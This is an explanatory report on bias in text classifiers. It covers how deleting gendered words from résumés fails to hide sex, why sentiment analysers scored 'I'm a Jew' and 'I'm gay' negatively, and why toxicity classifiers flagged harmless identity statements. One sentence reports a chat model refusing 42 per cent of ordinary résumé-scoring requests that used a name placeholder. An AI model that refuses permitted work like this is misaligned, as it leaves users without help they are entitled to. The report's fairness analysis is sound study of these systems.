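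In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) wrote résumés without names for jobs in Singapore and asked a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, to guess each applicant's sex. The model guessed better when the résumés contained more clues. Its F1 score, which reflects both missed cases and false alarms and is 1 for perfect guesses, was 0.47 when the résumés listed only the languages the applicant spoke. The score rose to 0.77 when the researchers added school and college activities, 0.86 when they also added volunteering, and 0.98 when they also added hobbies. People who saw all these details scored 0.96. The researchers deliberately chose stereotyped details, such as building computers for men and baking for women, so most real résumés will reveal less about the applicant's sex.

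### Where the weight of a deleted word goes

Deleting a word from the training data can also change the weights of the words that remain. In the Amazon example, with its 10,000 invented résumés, the company hired 5 per cent of applicants whose résumés contained "women's" and 10 per cent of the rest. Suppose 200 of the 10,000 résumés mention softball, and softball itself made no difference to an applicant's chance of being hired.

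| | Résumés | Hired | Share hired |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Women's" and "softball" | 120 | 6 | 5% |
| "Women's" only | 280 | 14 | 5% |
| "Softball" only | 80 | 8 | 10% |
| Neither | 9,520 | 952 | 10% |

A model with both words as features learns a weight of −0.75 for "women's" and zero for "softball". Deleting "women's" and retraining the model changes the weight for "softball" to −0.37. Of the 200 résumés with "softball", 14 led to a job, compared with 966 of the 9,800 without it. The odds are 0.075 and 0.109, and the logarithm of their ratio is −0.37. This is about half of the old penalty for "women's", and "softball" receives it only because it often appeared alongside the deleted word. The model now also penalises 80 applicants it did not penalise before, including any men who play softball.

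In this example, deleting "women's" removes the penalty for the 280 applicants whose résumés had no other word correlated with gender. Real résumés would contain other such words, and the model could shift some of the penalty to each of them.

If the engineers had instead set the weight of "women's" to zero in the finished model, without retraining, the weight of "softball" would have stayed at zero. This edit works less well when the model has spread a penalty over several words. Tschantz notes that one common form of regularisation splits the weight equally between two features that always occur together, so setting one to zero leaves the other with its half. Dastin's sources did not explain how Amazon made its edits.

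For linear regression, which predicts a quantity such as a salary, there is a formula for the shift. Žliobaitė (2017), in *Fairness-aware machine learning*, imagines a society in which everyone earns 1,000 a month plus 100 for each year of education, but immigrants get 500 less. A data scientist deletes the immigrant variable and fits a model to the salaries of ten people. The weight on education changes by

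shift = β × Cov(x, s) / Var(x)

Here β is the effect of the deleted variable s (−500), Cov(x, s) measures how much education, x, and s vary together (−0.65 in this data), and Var(x) measures how much education varies (11.61). The shift is 28, so the model adds 128 in pay for each year of education instead of 100. Immigrants in the example have less education, so this puts them at a disadvantage.

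Deleting the variable still removes most of the unfair difference, but not all of it. The five immigrants earn 760 less than the five natives on average, and education accounts for 260 of that. Under the new model, they would earn 333 less. Collecting more data of the same kind would not remove the remaining unfairness. Žliobaitė recommends keeping the variable during training, so that education gets its correct weight of 100, and then replacing the immigrant term with the same constant for everyone.

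Removing the gender variable from the data sometimes has almost no effect. *A survey of bias in Machine Learning* (2020) tested this on a standard income dataset, and both the accuracy of the models and the disparity between men and women stayed almost the same.

### Biographies without "he" and "she"

The best-known experiment on deleting gendered words is *Bias in Bios* (De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues, 2019), which collected 397,340 online biographies covering 28 occupations, from professor to rapper. The researchers removed the opening sentence, which named the occupation, and trained classifiers to predict the occupation from the rest. The labels were reliable because they came from the biographies themselves rather than from a recruiter's opinion.

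A classifier that relied only on which words occurred, including names and pronouns, recognised 71 per cent of the male surgeons but only 54.5 per cent of the female ones. Women were 14.6 per cent of the surgeons in the test data but only 11.6 per cent of those it recognised, so a recruiter who searched with it would see a smaller share of women than the profession has. Across occupations, the rarer women were in a job, the worse the classifier generally was at recognising them compared with men.

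The researchers then deleted first names, pronouns and titles such as "Mrs", and trained the classifiers again. The gaps shrank and accuracy stayed about the same. But some gaps were still large, and the correlation between the gaps and the share of women in each occupation fell only from 0.85 to 0.74.

To find out how much information about sex was left, De-Arteaga and colleagues trained more classifiers to guess a person's sex from the edited biographies, using equal numbers of men and women from each occupation. These were right 65.5 to 68.2 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing. The researchers had not deleted "women", "husband" or "mother", and their neural network put more weight on "women" after the pronouns were deleted, as happened with "softball" in the invented example. Deleting those words as well would probably have helped, but so many others were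 correlated with sex that the researchers thought it unfeasible to delete them all. Some of the differences between men's and women's biographies may also exist because men and women in the same occupation do different kinds of work.

Another approach is to leave the text alone and change how the program represents words. Many classifiers use word vectors, lists of numbers that represent each word based on the words that tend to appear near it. These vectors can absorb stereotypes from ordinary text. A standard method for reducing gender stereotypes in them uses pairs such as "he" and "she" to find the direction in which male and female words differ. It removes the component along that direction from gender-neutral words such as "nurse", but keeps it in words such as "she", whose meaning includes gender.

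*Debiasing Embeddings for Reduced Gender Bias in Text Classification* (Prost, Thain and Bolukbasi, 2019) tested this method on the same biographies. The gap in the table is the average difference between the shares of men and women whose occupation the classifier recognised. The last column gives the accuracy of a second classifier that guessed a person's sex from the first classifier's internal representation of the biography.

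| | Accuracy on occupation | Gap (percentage points) | Accuracy on sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original word vectors | 81.8% | 9.1 | 86% |
| Gendered words deleted | 80.4% | 7.0 | 68% |
| Standard cleaning | 80.7% | 11.9 | 88% |
| Strong cleaning | 81.7% | 6.9 | 66% |

Standard cleaning made the gap worse. About 95 per cent of the words in a biography are neutral, but their original vectors had small, haphazard gender components that masked the clear signal from words like "she". Cleaning removed this noise and made the signal easier to use.

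Strong cleaning removes the gender component from every word and gives "he" and "she" the same vector. It narrowed the gap as much as deletion did and barely reduced accuracy. Both steps were necessary, because removing the component without merging the pairs gave a gap of 10.3 points, which is worse than doing nothing. Even after strong cleaning, the second classifier correctly predicted a person's sex two-thirds of the time.

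### Removing gendered words from real résumés

The closest test of what Amazon attempted is Parasurama and Sedoc's *Degendering Resumes for Fair Algorithmic Resume Screening* (2021), which used real résumés rather than biographies. The researchers had 709,000 of them, from applicants to eight American IT firms. Men and women tend to have different jobs, which would make their résumés easy to tell apart, so the researchers matched 174,000 men with 174,000 women who had similar experience, degrees and skills. They then removed more and more from the text and measured how well a classifier could still tell the sexes apart. The score is the chance that the classifier rates a randomly chosen man's résumé as more likely to be a man's than a randomly chosen woman's, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

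| Removed from the résumés | Classifier | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Logistic regression | 0.85 |
| Names, email addresses and links | Logistic regression | 0.78 |
| Also 29 gendered words | Logistic regression | 0.75 |
| Also hobbies | Logistic regression | 0.75 |
| The same | Neural network | 0.82 |
| Also the 1,000 most telling terms | Neural network | 0.78 |
| Also the 10,000 most telling terms | Neural network | 0.72 |
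| Also the 40,000 most telling terms | Neural network | 0.54 |

"Women's" was among the 29 gendered words, and deleting all of them lowered the score by only 0.03. The remaining clues included "Wellesley" (a women's college) and "ballet" for women, and "intramural" and "forklift" for men. Removing hobbies made hardly any difference, unlike in the Singapore test, where researchers had planted hobbies in every résumé.

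The researchers also trained a model to predict which applicants the firms had called back. Deleting words did not harm its predictions until the score for guessing sex had fallen to about 0.7. Further deletions made them worse, and by the time sex was almost completely hidden, the model was useless. Words that reveal sex often also describe skills and experience.

The researchers did not retrain the neural network after each round of deletions. A retrained network might have found other clues, so sex was probably less well hidden than the lowest scores suggest. They also judged the screening model by how well it agreed with the firms' past decisions. If recruiters had favoured men, some of the drop in agreement came from removing that bias, and hiding sex harmed the screening less than it appeared to.

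Another technique, adversarial learning, removes information about the applicant's sex during training instead of deleting words. One part of the system learns to predict the label, while a second part, the adversary, learns to predict the applicant's sex from the first part's internal representation. Training rewards the first part for accurate predictions and penalises it whenever the adversary succeeds. In principle, this removes what a word reveals about sex while keeping whatever else is useful about it.

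But even if one adversary fails to find the information, a stronger one might. In the résumé experiment, logistic regression scored 0.75 and the neural network scored 0.82 on the same text. Adversarial learning also requires knowing the sex of the people in the training data. And if a skill is much more common among men, the system may have to discard some information about the skill to stop the adversary from predicting sex.

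### Anonymised résumés and language models

Studies from 2026 support the older finding that anonymised text still reveals sex, and one found a new way for clues about sex to enter the text. Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, gave language models 30 anonymous profiles of German job-seekers and asked them to write résumés for each profile under 40 different names. The qualifications stayed the same, so any difference in wording came from the name or from chance. The researchers then removed the names and replaced male and female job titles with neutral forms.

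A simple logistic regression could still tell the résumés written for men from those written for women. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing, it scored 0.90 for ChatGPT, 0.92 for Gemini and 0.75 for a version of Qwen, an open model. The most consistent clue was "Fachkraft", a gender-neutral word for a skilled worker, which the models used more often for women. Résumés written for people with Turkish names were almost impossible to tell from those written for people with German names. A chatbot asked to polish a résumé may therefore add a proxy for gender that was not in the original. Leaving the name out of the request is a simple precaution. Leininger and colleagues did not test whether an employer's software would act on these clues.

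In the Singapore experiment, Tan and colleagues tested the effect on selection by having 18 language models score 4,100 résumés. The versions with male hobbies and activities ranked above those with female ones in all four ethnic groups, by about one place out of eight. When the models compared résumés in pairs, men came out ahead in two groups and women in the other two. The models may also have been responding to relevant skills suggested by activities such as a robotics club. The researchers doubt that this explains everything, because the groups ranked similarly in male-dominated and female-dominated occupations. But their clearest evidence against the skills explanation comes from résumés that differed only in language, which concerns ethnicity and not sex.

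Women's names can also raise a résumé's score. In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026) gave five language models Japanese résumés that were identical except for the first name. Those with women's names scored 0.16 points higher on average, on a scale from 1 to 10. Telling the models to disregard name and gender made no significant difference. Replacing the name with a placeholder necessarily ended the advantage in the four models that the researchers could test, since the résumés differed only in the name. The fifth model, GPT-4o, refused 42 per cent of requests that contained the placeholder. Real résumés contain other cues to gender, and *Before a Human Reads the Name* (2026) includes some of them in its test, for instance by describing women as "caring" and men as "assertive".

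### The case for and against blind screening

Blind screening means hiding protected characteristics, and the most obvious clues to them, from the person or program making the decision. The main argument for it is that it helps even when it is incomplete. Deleting gendered words cut the average gap in the biographies by almost a quarter and lowered accuracy by 1.4 percentage points. A weak proxy can usually reproduce only part of a penalty, as "softball" did. Blind screening is also cheap, and it works on people as well as programs. De-Arteaga and colleagues compare it to the curtain that orchestras use at auditions. The curtain has brought more women into orchestras, even though candidates' shoes can reveal their gender unless the orchestra also puts down a carpet, as some do.

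Hiding gender only partly can create false confidence. Parasurama and Sedoc quote a recruiting software supplier that advertises anonymisation as a way to reach diversity goals, but their results show that removing names does not make résumés anonymous to an algorithm. An employer that never records applicants' sex also cannot compare how often it selects men and women, so it may not notice if the blind system is unfair.

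Withholding group data from a model can even hurt the group this should protect, because the same fact may mean different things for different people. *Algorithmic Fairness in Business Analytics* (2022) gives the example of college grades, which may predict job performance differently for graduates who were the first in their family to attend college. A model with data on family background can allow for this, while a model without it has to treat everyone's grades the same way. Li and colleagues' model with the uncertainty bonus likewise chose fewer Black and Hispanic applicants when it had no data on race, ethnicity and sex. Where a language model favours women's names, as in the Japanese test, hiding the names removes women's advantage.

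Removing every correlate of sex would also remove much of what employers need to know about applicants' skills, but correcting for sex more precisely usually requires data on it. The most promising approach is Žliobaitė's proposal to use that data for training and testing but not for individual decisions. An employer can then keep the model from penalising "softball" for its association with women, without showing anyone's sex to the recruiter or the finished model.

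The data may be hard to get, particularly for characteristics other than sex. *Using sensitive data to prevent AI discrimination*, an article from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, explains that European data protection law in principle bans the use of data on ethnicity, religion and sexual preference, which can prevent an organisation from checking its own system for bias. *What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand* (2020) lists methods that avoid collecting such data, some of which infer a person's group from proxies. An auditor who does this uses the same clues that make blind screening fail, and will put some people in the wrong group.

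## Why a sentiment analyser scored "I'm a Jew" and "I'm gay" as negative

A résumé usually gives only clues to an applicant's sex, but many texts name a person's group outright, with words such as "Jewish", "gay" and "Muslim". These words are called identity terms. In October 2017, a journalist reported that a Google product gave negative scores to sentences that only stated the writer's religion or sexual orientation.

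### The scores and Google's apology

Google's Cloud Natural Language API, which opened to the public in July 2016, lets other companies' programs send text to Google for analysis. One of its functions, sentiment analysis, estimates whether a text expresses positive or negative feeling and gives it a score from −1 to 1.

Andrew Thompson was trying out the service for a project when it began to return odd scores, so he gave it some simple sentences about religion. His results appeared in Motherboard's *Google's Sentiment Analyzer Thinks Being Gay Is Bad* (2017). Scores also appeared in Engadget's *Google's sentiment analysis API is just as biased as humans* (2017) and PinkNews' *Google's new artificial intelligence bot thinks gay people are bad*.

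| Text | Score | Source |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm a Sikh" | More positive than "I'm Christian" | Motherboard |
| "I'm Christian" | Positive | Motherboard |
| "I'm straight" | 0 or 0.1 | Engadget (0), PinkNews (0.1) |
| "I'm a dog" | Neutral | Motherboard |
| "Gay bar" | −0.1 | PinkNews |
| "I'm a Jew" | Slightly negative | Motherboard |
| "I'm gay" | −0.2 | Engadget |
| "I'm homosexual" | −0.4 | Engadget, PinkNews |

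Thompson found that the analyser consistently scored people's names and words for men and women as neutral. Google replied that it worked hard to avoid bias but "we don't always get it right", apologised, and promised to correct "this specific case". It declined to tell Motherboard how it had trained the model and has never published the cause.

The evidence is about a dozen phrases, chosen by people who were looking for strange results. It shows that the errors happened, which Google admitted, but not how often the tool made such errors or which groups fared worst.

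### How a word gets a score that nobody gave it

The most likely explanation starts with word vectors, which a program usually builds from a huge collection of web text. Words that appear in similar contexts, such as "excellent" and "superb", get similar vectors. Developers then train a classifier on a much smaller set of words or reviews that people have rated as positive or negative, using the vectors as features. The classifier can score any word that has a vector, including words that nobody rated.

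Real vectors often have about 300 numbers, and a person can't read a meaning off any one of them. In an invented example with only two, the first number is how many of every ten sentences with the word also contain a friendly word, such as "welcome". The second is how many contain a hostile word, such as "threat". People have rated only "wonderful" and "awful". Suppose that training on these two words, with a penalty on large weights, settles on a weight of 0.5 for friendly company and −0.5 for hostile company. The sum is then

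z = 0.5 × friendly − 0.5 × hostile

The logistic function turns z into a probability p, and 2p − 1 puts the result on a scale from −1 to 1.

| Word | Friendly | Hostile | Rating by people | z | Sentiment score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wonderful | 4 | 1 | Positive | 1.5 | 0.64 |
| Awful | 1 | 4 | Negative | −1.5 | −0.64 |
| Christian | 3 | 2 | None | 0.5 | 0.24 |
| Jewish | 3 | 3 | None | 0 | 0 |
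| Jew | 2 | 3 | None | −0.5 | −0.24 |

If "I'm" and "a" are neutral, the negative score for "Jew" makes "I'm a Jew" negative. The association behind that score came from the web text, so checking the ratings would not reveal the problem. The ratings contained no mistakes, and no rated example mentioned religion. "Spielberg", by contrast, got its weight from film reviews that contained the name.

"Jew" and "Jewish" score differently in the example because different people use them. According to Motherboard, researchers investigated in 2006 why an antisemitic site called Jew Watch was Google's top result for "Jew". They found that hate sites tended to write "Jew", while news sites and other sources more often wrote "Jewish". A model that learns from which words appear together could easily give "Jew" a lower score as a result. The scores for "gay" and "homosexual" also fit this explanation,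 since the two words mean nearly the same thing but probably occur in different kinds of text.

A traditional word vector also combines all the meanings of a word. "Straight" occurs in "straight line" and "straight away", so its score is a poor measure of how the model treats heterosexual people. The contrast between "I'm straight" and "I'm gay" is therefore weaker evidence of bias than it looks, although a negative score for "I'm gay" is wrong regardless of how "I'm straight" scores.

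### Measuring prejudice in word vectors

The best-known evidence that vectors absorb prejudice comes from *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, a 2016 draft of a paper that Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan published in *Science* in 2017. They adapted a psychological test that measures how quickly people pair words. People are faster at pairing flowers with pleasant words and insects with unpleasant ones than the other way round. The researchers replaced reaction times with the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

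association of a word = average cosine with pleasant words − average cosine with unpleasant words

In the invented example, "Jew" has a cosine of 0.74 with "wonderful" and 0.94 with "awful", so its association is −0.20. For "Christian" it is 0.20. To compare two groups of words, X and Y, the researchers calculated an effect size:

effect size = (average association of X − average association of Y) / standard deviation of the associations of all the words in X and Y

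"Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases" measured how much more strongly one group of words is associated with pleasant rather than unpleasant words than another group is, on a scale with a maximum of 2. Using vectors built from 840 billion words of web text, it found a value of 1.50 for flowers compared with insects, and 1.41 for European American names compared with African American names. Dividing the same names into two groups at random would produce a difference that large less than once in 100 million tries.

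The vectors also held accurate information. The strength of an occupation name's association with women had a correlation of 0.90 with the percentage of women in that occupation. Facts, harmless preferences and prejudices all enter the vectors in the same way, and Caliskan and her co-authors argue that an algorithm alone cannot tell them apart, so someone has to know which associations do harm.

The effect size measures how cleanly two groups of words separate, not how far apart they are. With only one word in each group, as with "Christian" and "Jew" above, it is always 2 or −2, however small the gap. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) cites a proof that the test systematically overestimates bias. Caliskan and her co-authors did not test words for religions or sexual orientations, but they predicted that a simple sentiment tool built on such vectors would score a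 film review lower if it contained an African American name instead of a European American one.

### A sentiment classifier built from standard parts

Robyn Speer, a developer of the language resource ConceptNet, built a classifier of this kind in July 2017, three months before the Motherboard article. ConceptNet's *How to make a racist AI without really trying* gives the full code. Speer trained a logistic regression on ready-made GloVe word vectors, which had been trained on web pages, and a standard list of positive and negative words. It correctly classified 95 per cent of the words held back for testing. The program scored a sentence by averaging the scores of its words.

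"Let's go get Italian food" scored 2.04 and "Let's go get Mexican food" scored 0.39, on a scale with no fixed minimum or maximum. "My name is Emily" scored 2.23, but "My name is Shaniqua" scored −0.47. For comparison, "this example is pretty cool" scored 3.89 and "meh, this example sucks" scored −1.18. Changing the name moved the score about half as far as changing praise to a complaint. Because the analyser averages over the words in a text, a name affects the score more in these short sentences than it would in a long review.

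Speer added 800 neutral words to the training data to teach the classifier that some words express no feeling, but the results hardly changed. Changing the vectors had a much larger effect. The last column below compares the variation in scores between four ethnic groups of names with the variation within each group. This ratio would be around 1 if ethnicity made no difference.

| Word vectors | Accuracy on rated words | Differences between groups of names |
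|---|---|---|
| GloVe (web pages) | 95.0% | 13.0 |
| word2vec (Google News) | 94.3% | 15.6 |
| ConceptNet Numberbatch | 97.5% | 3.8 |

Training on news text produced no less bias than training on web text. Numberbatch, Speer's own project, includes a step that removes some prejudiced associations, and Speer concludes that there is no trade-off between fairness and accuracy. The comparison only partly supports this, because Numberbatch also draws on a database of general knowledge, which may be why it was more accurate. But its results show that a classifier can work well without most of the bias.

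Google researchers Packer, Halpern and colleagues showed more directly, in *Text Embedding Models Contain Bias* (2018), that the vectors were the source of the bias. They trained classifiers on 2,000 film reviews using several sets of vectors, then added "reviewed by" and a name to the end of each of 100 short reviews. Average scores differed between groups of names, and the differences depended on which vectors the classifier used. The researchers confirmed that the film reviews were not the source by training another classifier on them without ready-made vectors.

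For religion, the closest test is by Sweeney and Najafian (2019), in *A Transparent Framework for Evaluating Unintended Demographic Bias in Word Embeddings*. They trained a classifier much like Speer's and had it estimate the probability that the name of each religion was a negative word. They rescaled these probabilities to add up to 1 and measured how far they were from equal shares:

D = Σ pᵢ × ln(pᵢ × t)

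Here pᵢ is the share of religion i, and t is the number of religions. D is zero if the classifier treats all the names alike. In the invented example, where the shares are 0.38 for "Christian" and 0.62 for "Jew", D would be 0.03. The researchers got 0.37 with GloVe, 0.10 with word2vec and 0.03 with ConceptNet's vectors. D measures how uneven the predictions were but doesn't show which religions the classifier rated most negative.

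The evidence on sexual orientation is weaker. Rozado (2020), in *Wide range screening of algorithmic bias in word embedding models*, compared seven sets of vectors using 3,623 words that people had labelled positive or negative. Words for Muslims were consistently closer to the negative words than words for Christians were. For sexual orientation, some models were neutral and others were biased in opposite directions. Google may have used different vectors, or the negative score for "I'm gay" may have had another cause.

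Google's neutral scores for names are also puzzling, because ready-made vectors show bias most reliably in names. Google's engineers may have corrected for names and overlooked identity terms. Or the tool may have learned to score "gay" as negative directly from rated texts in which people used it as an insult, which is closer to how toxicity classifiers go wrong.

### Two hundred systems in a competition

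Some readers objected to Speer that nobody serious built classifiers this way, according to ConceptNet's follow-up post, *You weren't supposed to actually implement it, Google* (2017). *Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems* (Kiritchenko and Mohammad, 2018) soon reported a much broader test. It analysed 219 submissions from 50 teams in a research competition, whose programs rated the emotions in tweets from 0 to 1. The teams also had to run their programs on 8,640 other sentences, and learned only afterwards what these were for. They were sentences such as "The conversation with Amanda was heartbreaking", with the name or a word such as "daughter" changed each time.

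The task of rating how positive a tweet was drew 36 submissions. Twenty-nine consistently gave higher scores to sentences with European American names, four gave higher scores to those with African American names, and three showed no significant difference. For gender, 22 scored sentences about women higher, nine scored sentences about men higher, and five showed no significant difference.

The gaps were mostly small. Among the systems with a consistent difference, the average gap was no more than 0.03, although the largest for a single pair of sentences was 0.34. A gap of 0.03 would rarely change how a person read a score, but it could affect a ranking of thousands of texts. With so many near-identical sentences, even a tiny gap is statistically significant if it is nearly always in the same direction.

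Most of the systems that passed the test did badly on the real tweets. On the tasks that rated anger, fear, joy and sadness, the systems with no significant gender difference had larger gaps between individual pairs than the other systems did, about 0.04 compared with 0.02. Their gaps went in both directions and cancelled out, so they appeared fair partly because of noise.

Kiritchenko and Mohammad also tested a simple program that learned only from the words in the rated tweets and used no vectors. It too showed small biases, so bias can come from the rated texts as well as the vectors. The study did not cover religion or sexual orientation.

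### Newer sentiment models

Most newer sentiment models calculate a new vector for each word in each sentence, so "gay" can have one vector in an insult and another in a self-description. This should reduce the problem, but it hasn't ended it. In Language Log's *Annals of AI bias* (2023), the linguist Mark Liberman discussed a sentiment model with 3.7 million downloads in the previous month. It still scored proposals to eat some cuisines as strongly negative, including −0.99 for Polish food.

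Kardkovács, Djennane and colleagues (2025) tested that model and 13 other popular ones in *BTC-SAM*. They had a language model write sentences about members of different groups, then rewrite each one for the other groups. A sentiment model failed a test if it gave any two versions different labels, or scores more than 0.2 apart.

| Identity changed | Groups | Tests failed |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 2 | 5.8% |
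| Age | 3 | 11.0% |
| Race | 5 | 11.2% |
| Nationality | 5 | 14.4% |
| Religion | 4 | 17.0% |
| Sexual orientation | 4 | 17.2% |
| Disability | 4 | 20.5% |

The failure rates for religion and sexual orientation are about three times the rate for gender, but they aren't directly comparable. Four versions of a sentence make six pairs and two make only one, so a test on religion has more chances to fail than one on gender. The failure rates also don't show which group got the lower score. The rewriting sometimes changed more than the identity, for example by having a Christian athlete train for basketball and a Jewish one for the Maccabiah Games. The researchers discarded 2,248 faulty tests, but similar differences may explain some of the remaining failures.

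The evidence on the large language models behind chatbots comes mainly from tasks related to sentiment analysis. *A word association network methodology for evaluating implicit biases in LLMs* (Abramski, Rossetti and Stella, 2025) compared the words that people and several such models associate with social groups, including religions and sexual orientations. The models' biases partly resembled people's. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) tested four recent models on detecting hate speech and found that changing only the identity term reversed their verdicts on between 0.9 and 10.5 per cent of hateful sentence patterns. Both results suggest that identity terms still influence these models, though neither shows that a current chatbot would call "I'm a Jew" negative.

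### Does the score only mirror society?

As Liberman points out, sentiment analysis is supposed to estimate the feeling a writer intends to express, not what the public thinks of the things the text mentions. "I'm a Jew" states a fact about the writer and expresses no negative feeling, so a negative score is an error at the tool's own task. A positive score for "I'm Christian" is an error for the same reason. People sometimes defend such scores by arguing that the model only reflects how society talks, but that would not make the scores correct estimates of the writer's feeling.

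The scores would not be a good measure of public opinion either. The web is not a representative sample of any population, and a few prolific hate sites can affect which words often appear near each other. The model in Liberman's post also gave "Let's go eat babies" a score of 0.97, even though few people hold that view.

The defence is more plausible for words that carry a judgement. *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases* (Prabhakaran, Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2019) notes that "he is like Hitler" and "he is like Gandhi" should get very different scores. But the model it tested also gave "I hate Rihanna" −0.6 and "I hate Katy Perry" only −0.1, even though both sentences express the same feeling. "I'm a Jew" is clearly neutral, so it should not get a negative score even if texts containing "Jew" are hostile more often than other texts. That pattern could justify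 a slightly negative guess for a text that the model cannot otherwise interpret.

The error matters when people act on the scores. Companies use sentiment analysis to measure customer satisfaction, and Speer had noticed in earlier work on restaurant reviews that Mexican restaurants scored lower for no good reason. If the phrase "gay bar" lowers a review's score, a gay bar could seem to have less satisfied customers than an equally good bar.

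### Correcting the scores

Google promised to correct the case Motherboard had found, which a company can do by adjusting the scores of a few words. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, told Motherboard that it was easy to get around each individual problem but very difficult to do so systematically. Packer and colleagues warn that a model trained to treat 50 test names equally could pass the test and still be biased against other names.

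A developer can avoid inherited associations by counting only words that people have rated. The program is no more biased than the people who made the list, but it misses every word that isn't on it. Speer also suggests letting the classifier infer scores, then having a person review them and set those of words such as names and nationalities to zero. This takes longer, but it requires someone to look at what the model has learned.

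Customers who buy a service like Google's cannot change the vectors or the training, but they can use a method that Prabhakaran and colleagues propose for names. It replaces the name with a range of alternatives, scores each version and averages the results. The same method could work for identity terms. With the invented scores above, "Christian" and "Jew" average out at zero, so a sentence gets the same result whichever word the writer used. Each text then needs several requests, and the customer must decide which words to swap, since averaging the scores for Hitler and Gandhi would remove a difference that should remain.

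## Why a toxicity classifier flagged "I am a gay man"

Google never published the cause of its sentiment analyser's errors, but researchers at Jigsaw, a unit of Google's parent company, found the cause of a similar fault in toxicity scores. In 2017 Jigsaw launched Perspective, a service that rates how toxic a comment is from 0 to 1. Users soon found that it gave high scores to harmless comments about certain groups. One example comes from a press report in the AI Incident Database, and others come from a tutorial for TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, and from Jigsaw's slides on the website of Data Council, a conference organiser.

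| Comment | Toxicity score | Source |
|---|---|---|
| "I am a gay black woman" | 0.87 | AI Incident Database |
| "The Gay and Lesbian Film Festival starts today" | 0.82 | Data Council |
| "Being transgender is independent of sexual orientation" | 0.52 | Data Council |
| "I am a lesbian" | 0.51 | TensorFlow |
| "A Muslim is someone who follows or practices Islam" | 0.46 | Data Council |
| "I am a man" | 0.20 | TensorFlow |

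The slides attribute their scores to a "naively trained model", which may not have been Perspective. Fortune (2017) reported that the words in question appeared mostly in comments with swearing or other offensive language.

In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (2017), Dixon, Li and colleagues tested this explanation on a classifier similar to Perspective's first version. They counted how often identity terms occurred in toxic comments, then changed the training data to see whether this reduced the errors.

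### Counting identity terms in toxic comments

The classifier was trained on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors discuss articles. People had labelled each comment as toxic or not, with "toxic" meaning rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to drive someone out of a discussion. The classifier was a convolutional neural network, which slides small filters along a text, so it could respond to short phrases as well as single words. It gave unreasonably high toxicity scores to sentences such as "I am a gay man".

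The researchers drew up a list of 51 identity terms and published the frequencies of 13 of them. "Gay" appeared in 3 per cent of toxic comments but only 0.5 per cent of all comments. Bayes' rule converts these figures into the share of comments with the word that are toxic:

P(toxic | word) = P(word | toxic) × P(toxic) / P(word)

The missing number is P(toxic), the share of all comments that are toxic. It was 9.6 per cent in the researchers' test data, which came from the same source. For "gay", the result is 0.03 × 0.096 / 0.005 = 0.576, or about 58 per cent.

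| Term | Share of toxic comments with the term | Share of all comments with the term | Estimated share of comments with the term that are toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gay | 3% | 0.5% | 58% |
| Queer | 0.3% | 0.06% | 48% |
| Homosexual | 0.8% | 0.2% | 38% |
| Lesbian | 0.1% | 0.04% | 24% |
| Muslim | 0.2% | 0.1% | 19% |
| Black | 0.7% | 0.6% | 11% |
| Heterosexual | 0.02% | 0.03% | 6% |
| Bisexual | 0.01% | 0.03% | 3% |

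These estimates are rough because the published frequencies appear to be rounded to one significant figure. The true share for "Muslim" could be about 10 to 25 per cent. *Demographics Should Not Be the Reason of Toxicity* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2020) gives direct counts for a few terms, using the full set of 159,686 comments. Of the 868 comments with "gay", 57.4 per cent were toxic, as were 34.4 per cent of the 202 with "homosexual". The published frequencies do not include "Jewish", so they can't be used to make the same calculation for a sentence like "I'm a Jew".

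In a logistic regression with "gay" as its only feature, these counts would give the word a weight of about 2.57. A comment that would score 0.10 without the word would score 0.59 with it, enough to cross a threshold of 0.5.

The bias seems to have come from the comments rather than their labels. Google's *Pinpointing the Bias*, a lesson for developers, reports that Jigsaw checked the labels of Perspective's training data before the launch. After users complained, a second audit found that most comments with identity terms for race, religion and gender were toxic, and that people had labelled them correctly. (In the Wikipedia data, "gay" is the only term in the table for which more than half the comments were toxic.) Amazon's tool may have learned from unfair decisions, and the St George's program certainly did, but more careful labelling would not have removed Perspective's bias, because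 people had used these words mostly to insult others.

Biased raters could still have contributed. Conversation AI, Jigsaw's research project on online discussion, notes that this bias is hard to detect because developers usually know little about the people who label the data.

### Why the model did not learn from context

A convolutional network can in principle learn that "gay" is harmless in "I am a gay man" and hostile in some other phrases, but it will do so only if the distinction reduces its errors on the training data.

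Suppose the data contain 100 short comments with "gay", 95 toxic and five harmless. A model that treats the word itself as toxic gets five of these wrong, or 0.004 per cent of all 127,820 comments. Using the surrounding words could correct at most five mistakes, so training does little to make the model use them. Even if training did more to correct those mistakes, the model could memorise the five comments without learning to recognise a self-description.

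Now suppose someone adds 900 harmless comments containing "gay". The same shortcut produces 905 mistakes, and the model can avoid them only by using the other words in each comment to pick out the 95 toxic ones.

Short comments are the hardest case. Toxic comments tend to be shorter than harmless ones, and the skew in identity terms was greatest among short comments. A short comment also gives the model fewer other words to weigh against an identity term. "I am a gay man" has only four words besides "gay".

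### Testing with sentence templates

Ordinary test data contain too few identity terms to reveal the problem. Dixon and colleagues had 31,866 test comments, but only about six contained "transgender" if the word was as rare there as in the training data.

They therefore filled templates such as "I am a [identity] person, ask me anything" and "I hate all [identity]" with the terms on their list, producing 77,000 sentences, half of them toxic. Every term appeared in the same sentences, so any difference in the results had to come from the term.

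To summarise the differences, the researchers calculated a false positive rate for each term t and compared it with the rate for all the sentences:

false positive equality difference = Σ |FPR − FPRₜ|

If three terms have false positive rates of 40, 15 and 5 per cent and the overall rate is 20 per cent, the absolute differences from the overall rate add up to 0.20 + 0.05 + 0.15 = 0.40. The sum would be zero if every term had the same false positive rate. The researchers calculated the same sum for false negatives.

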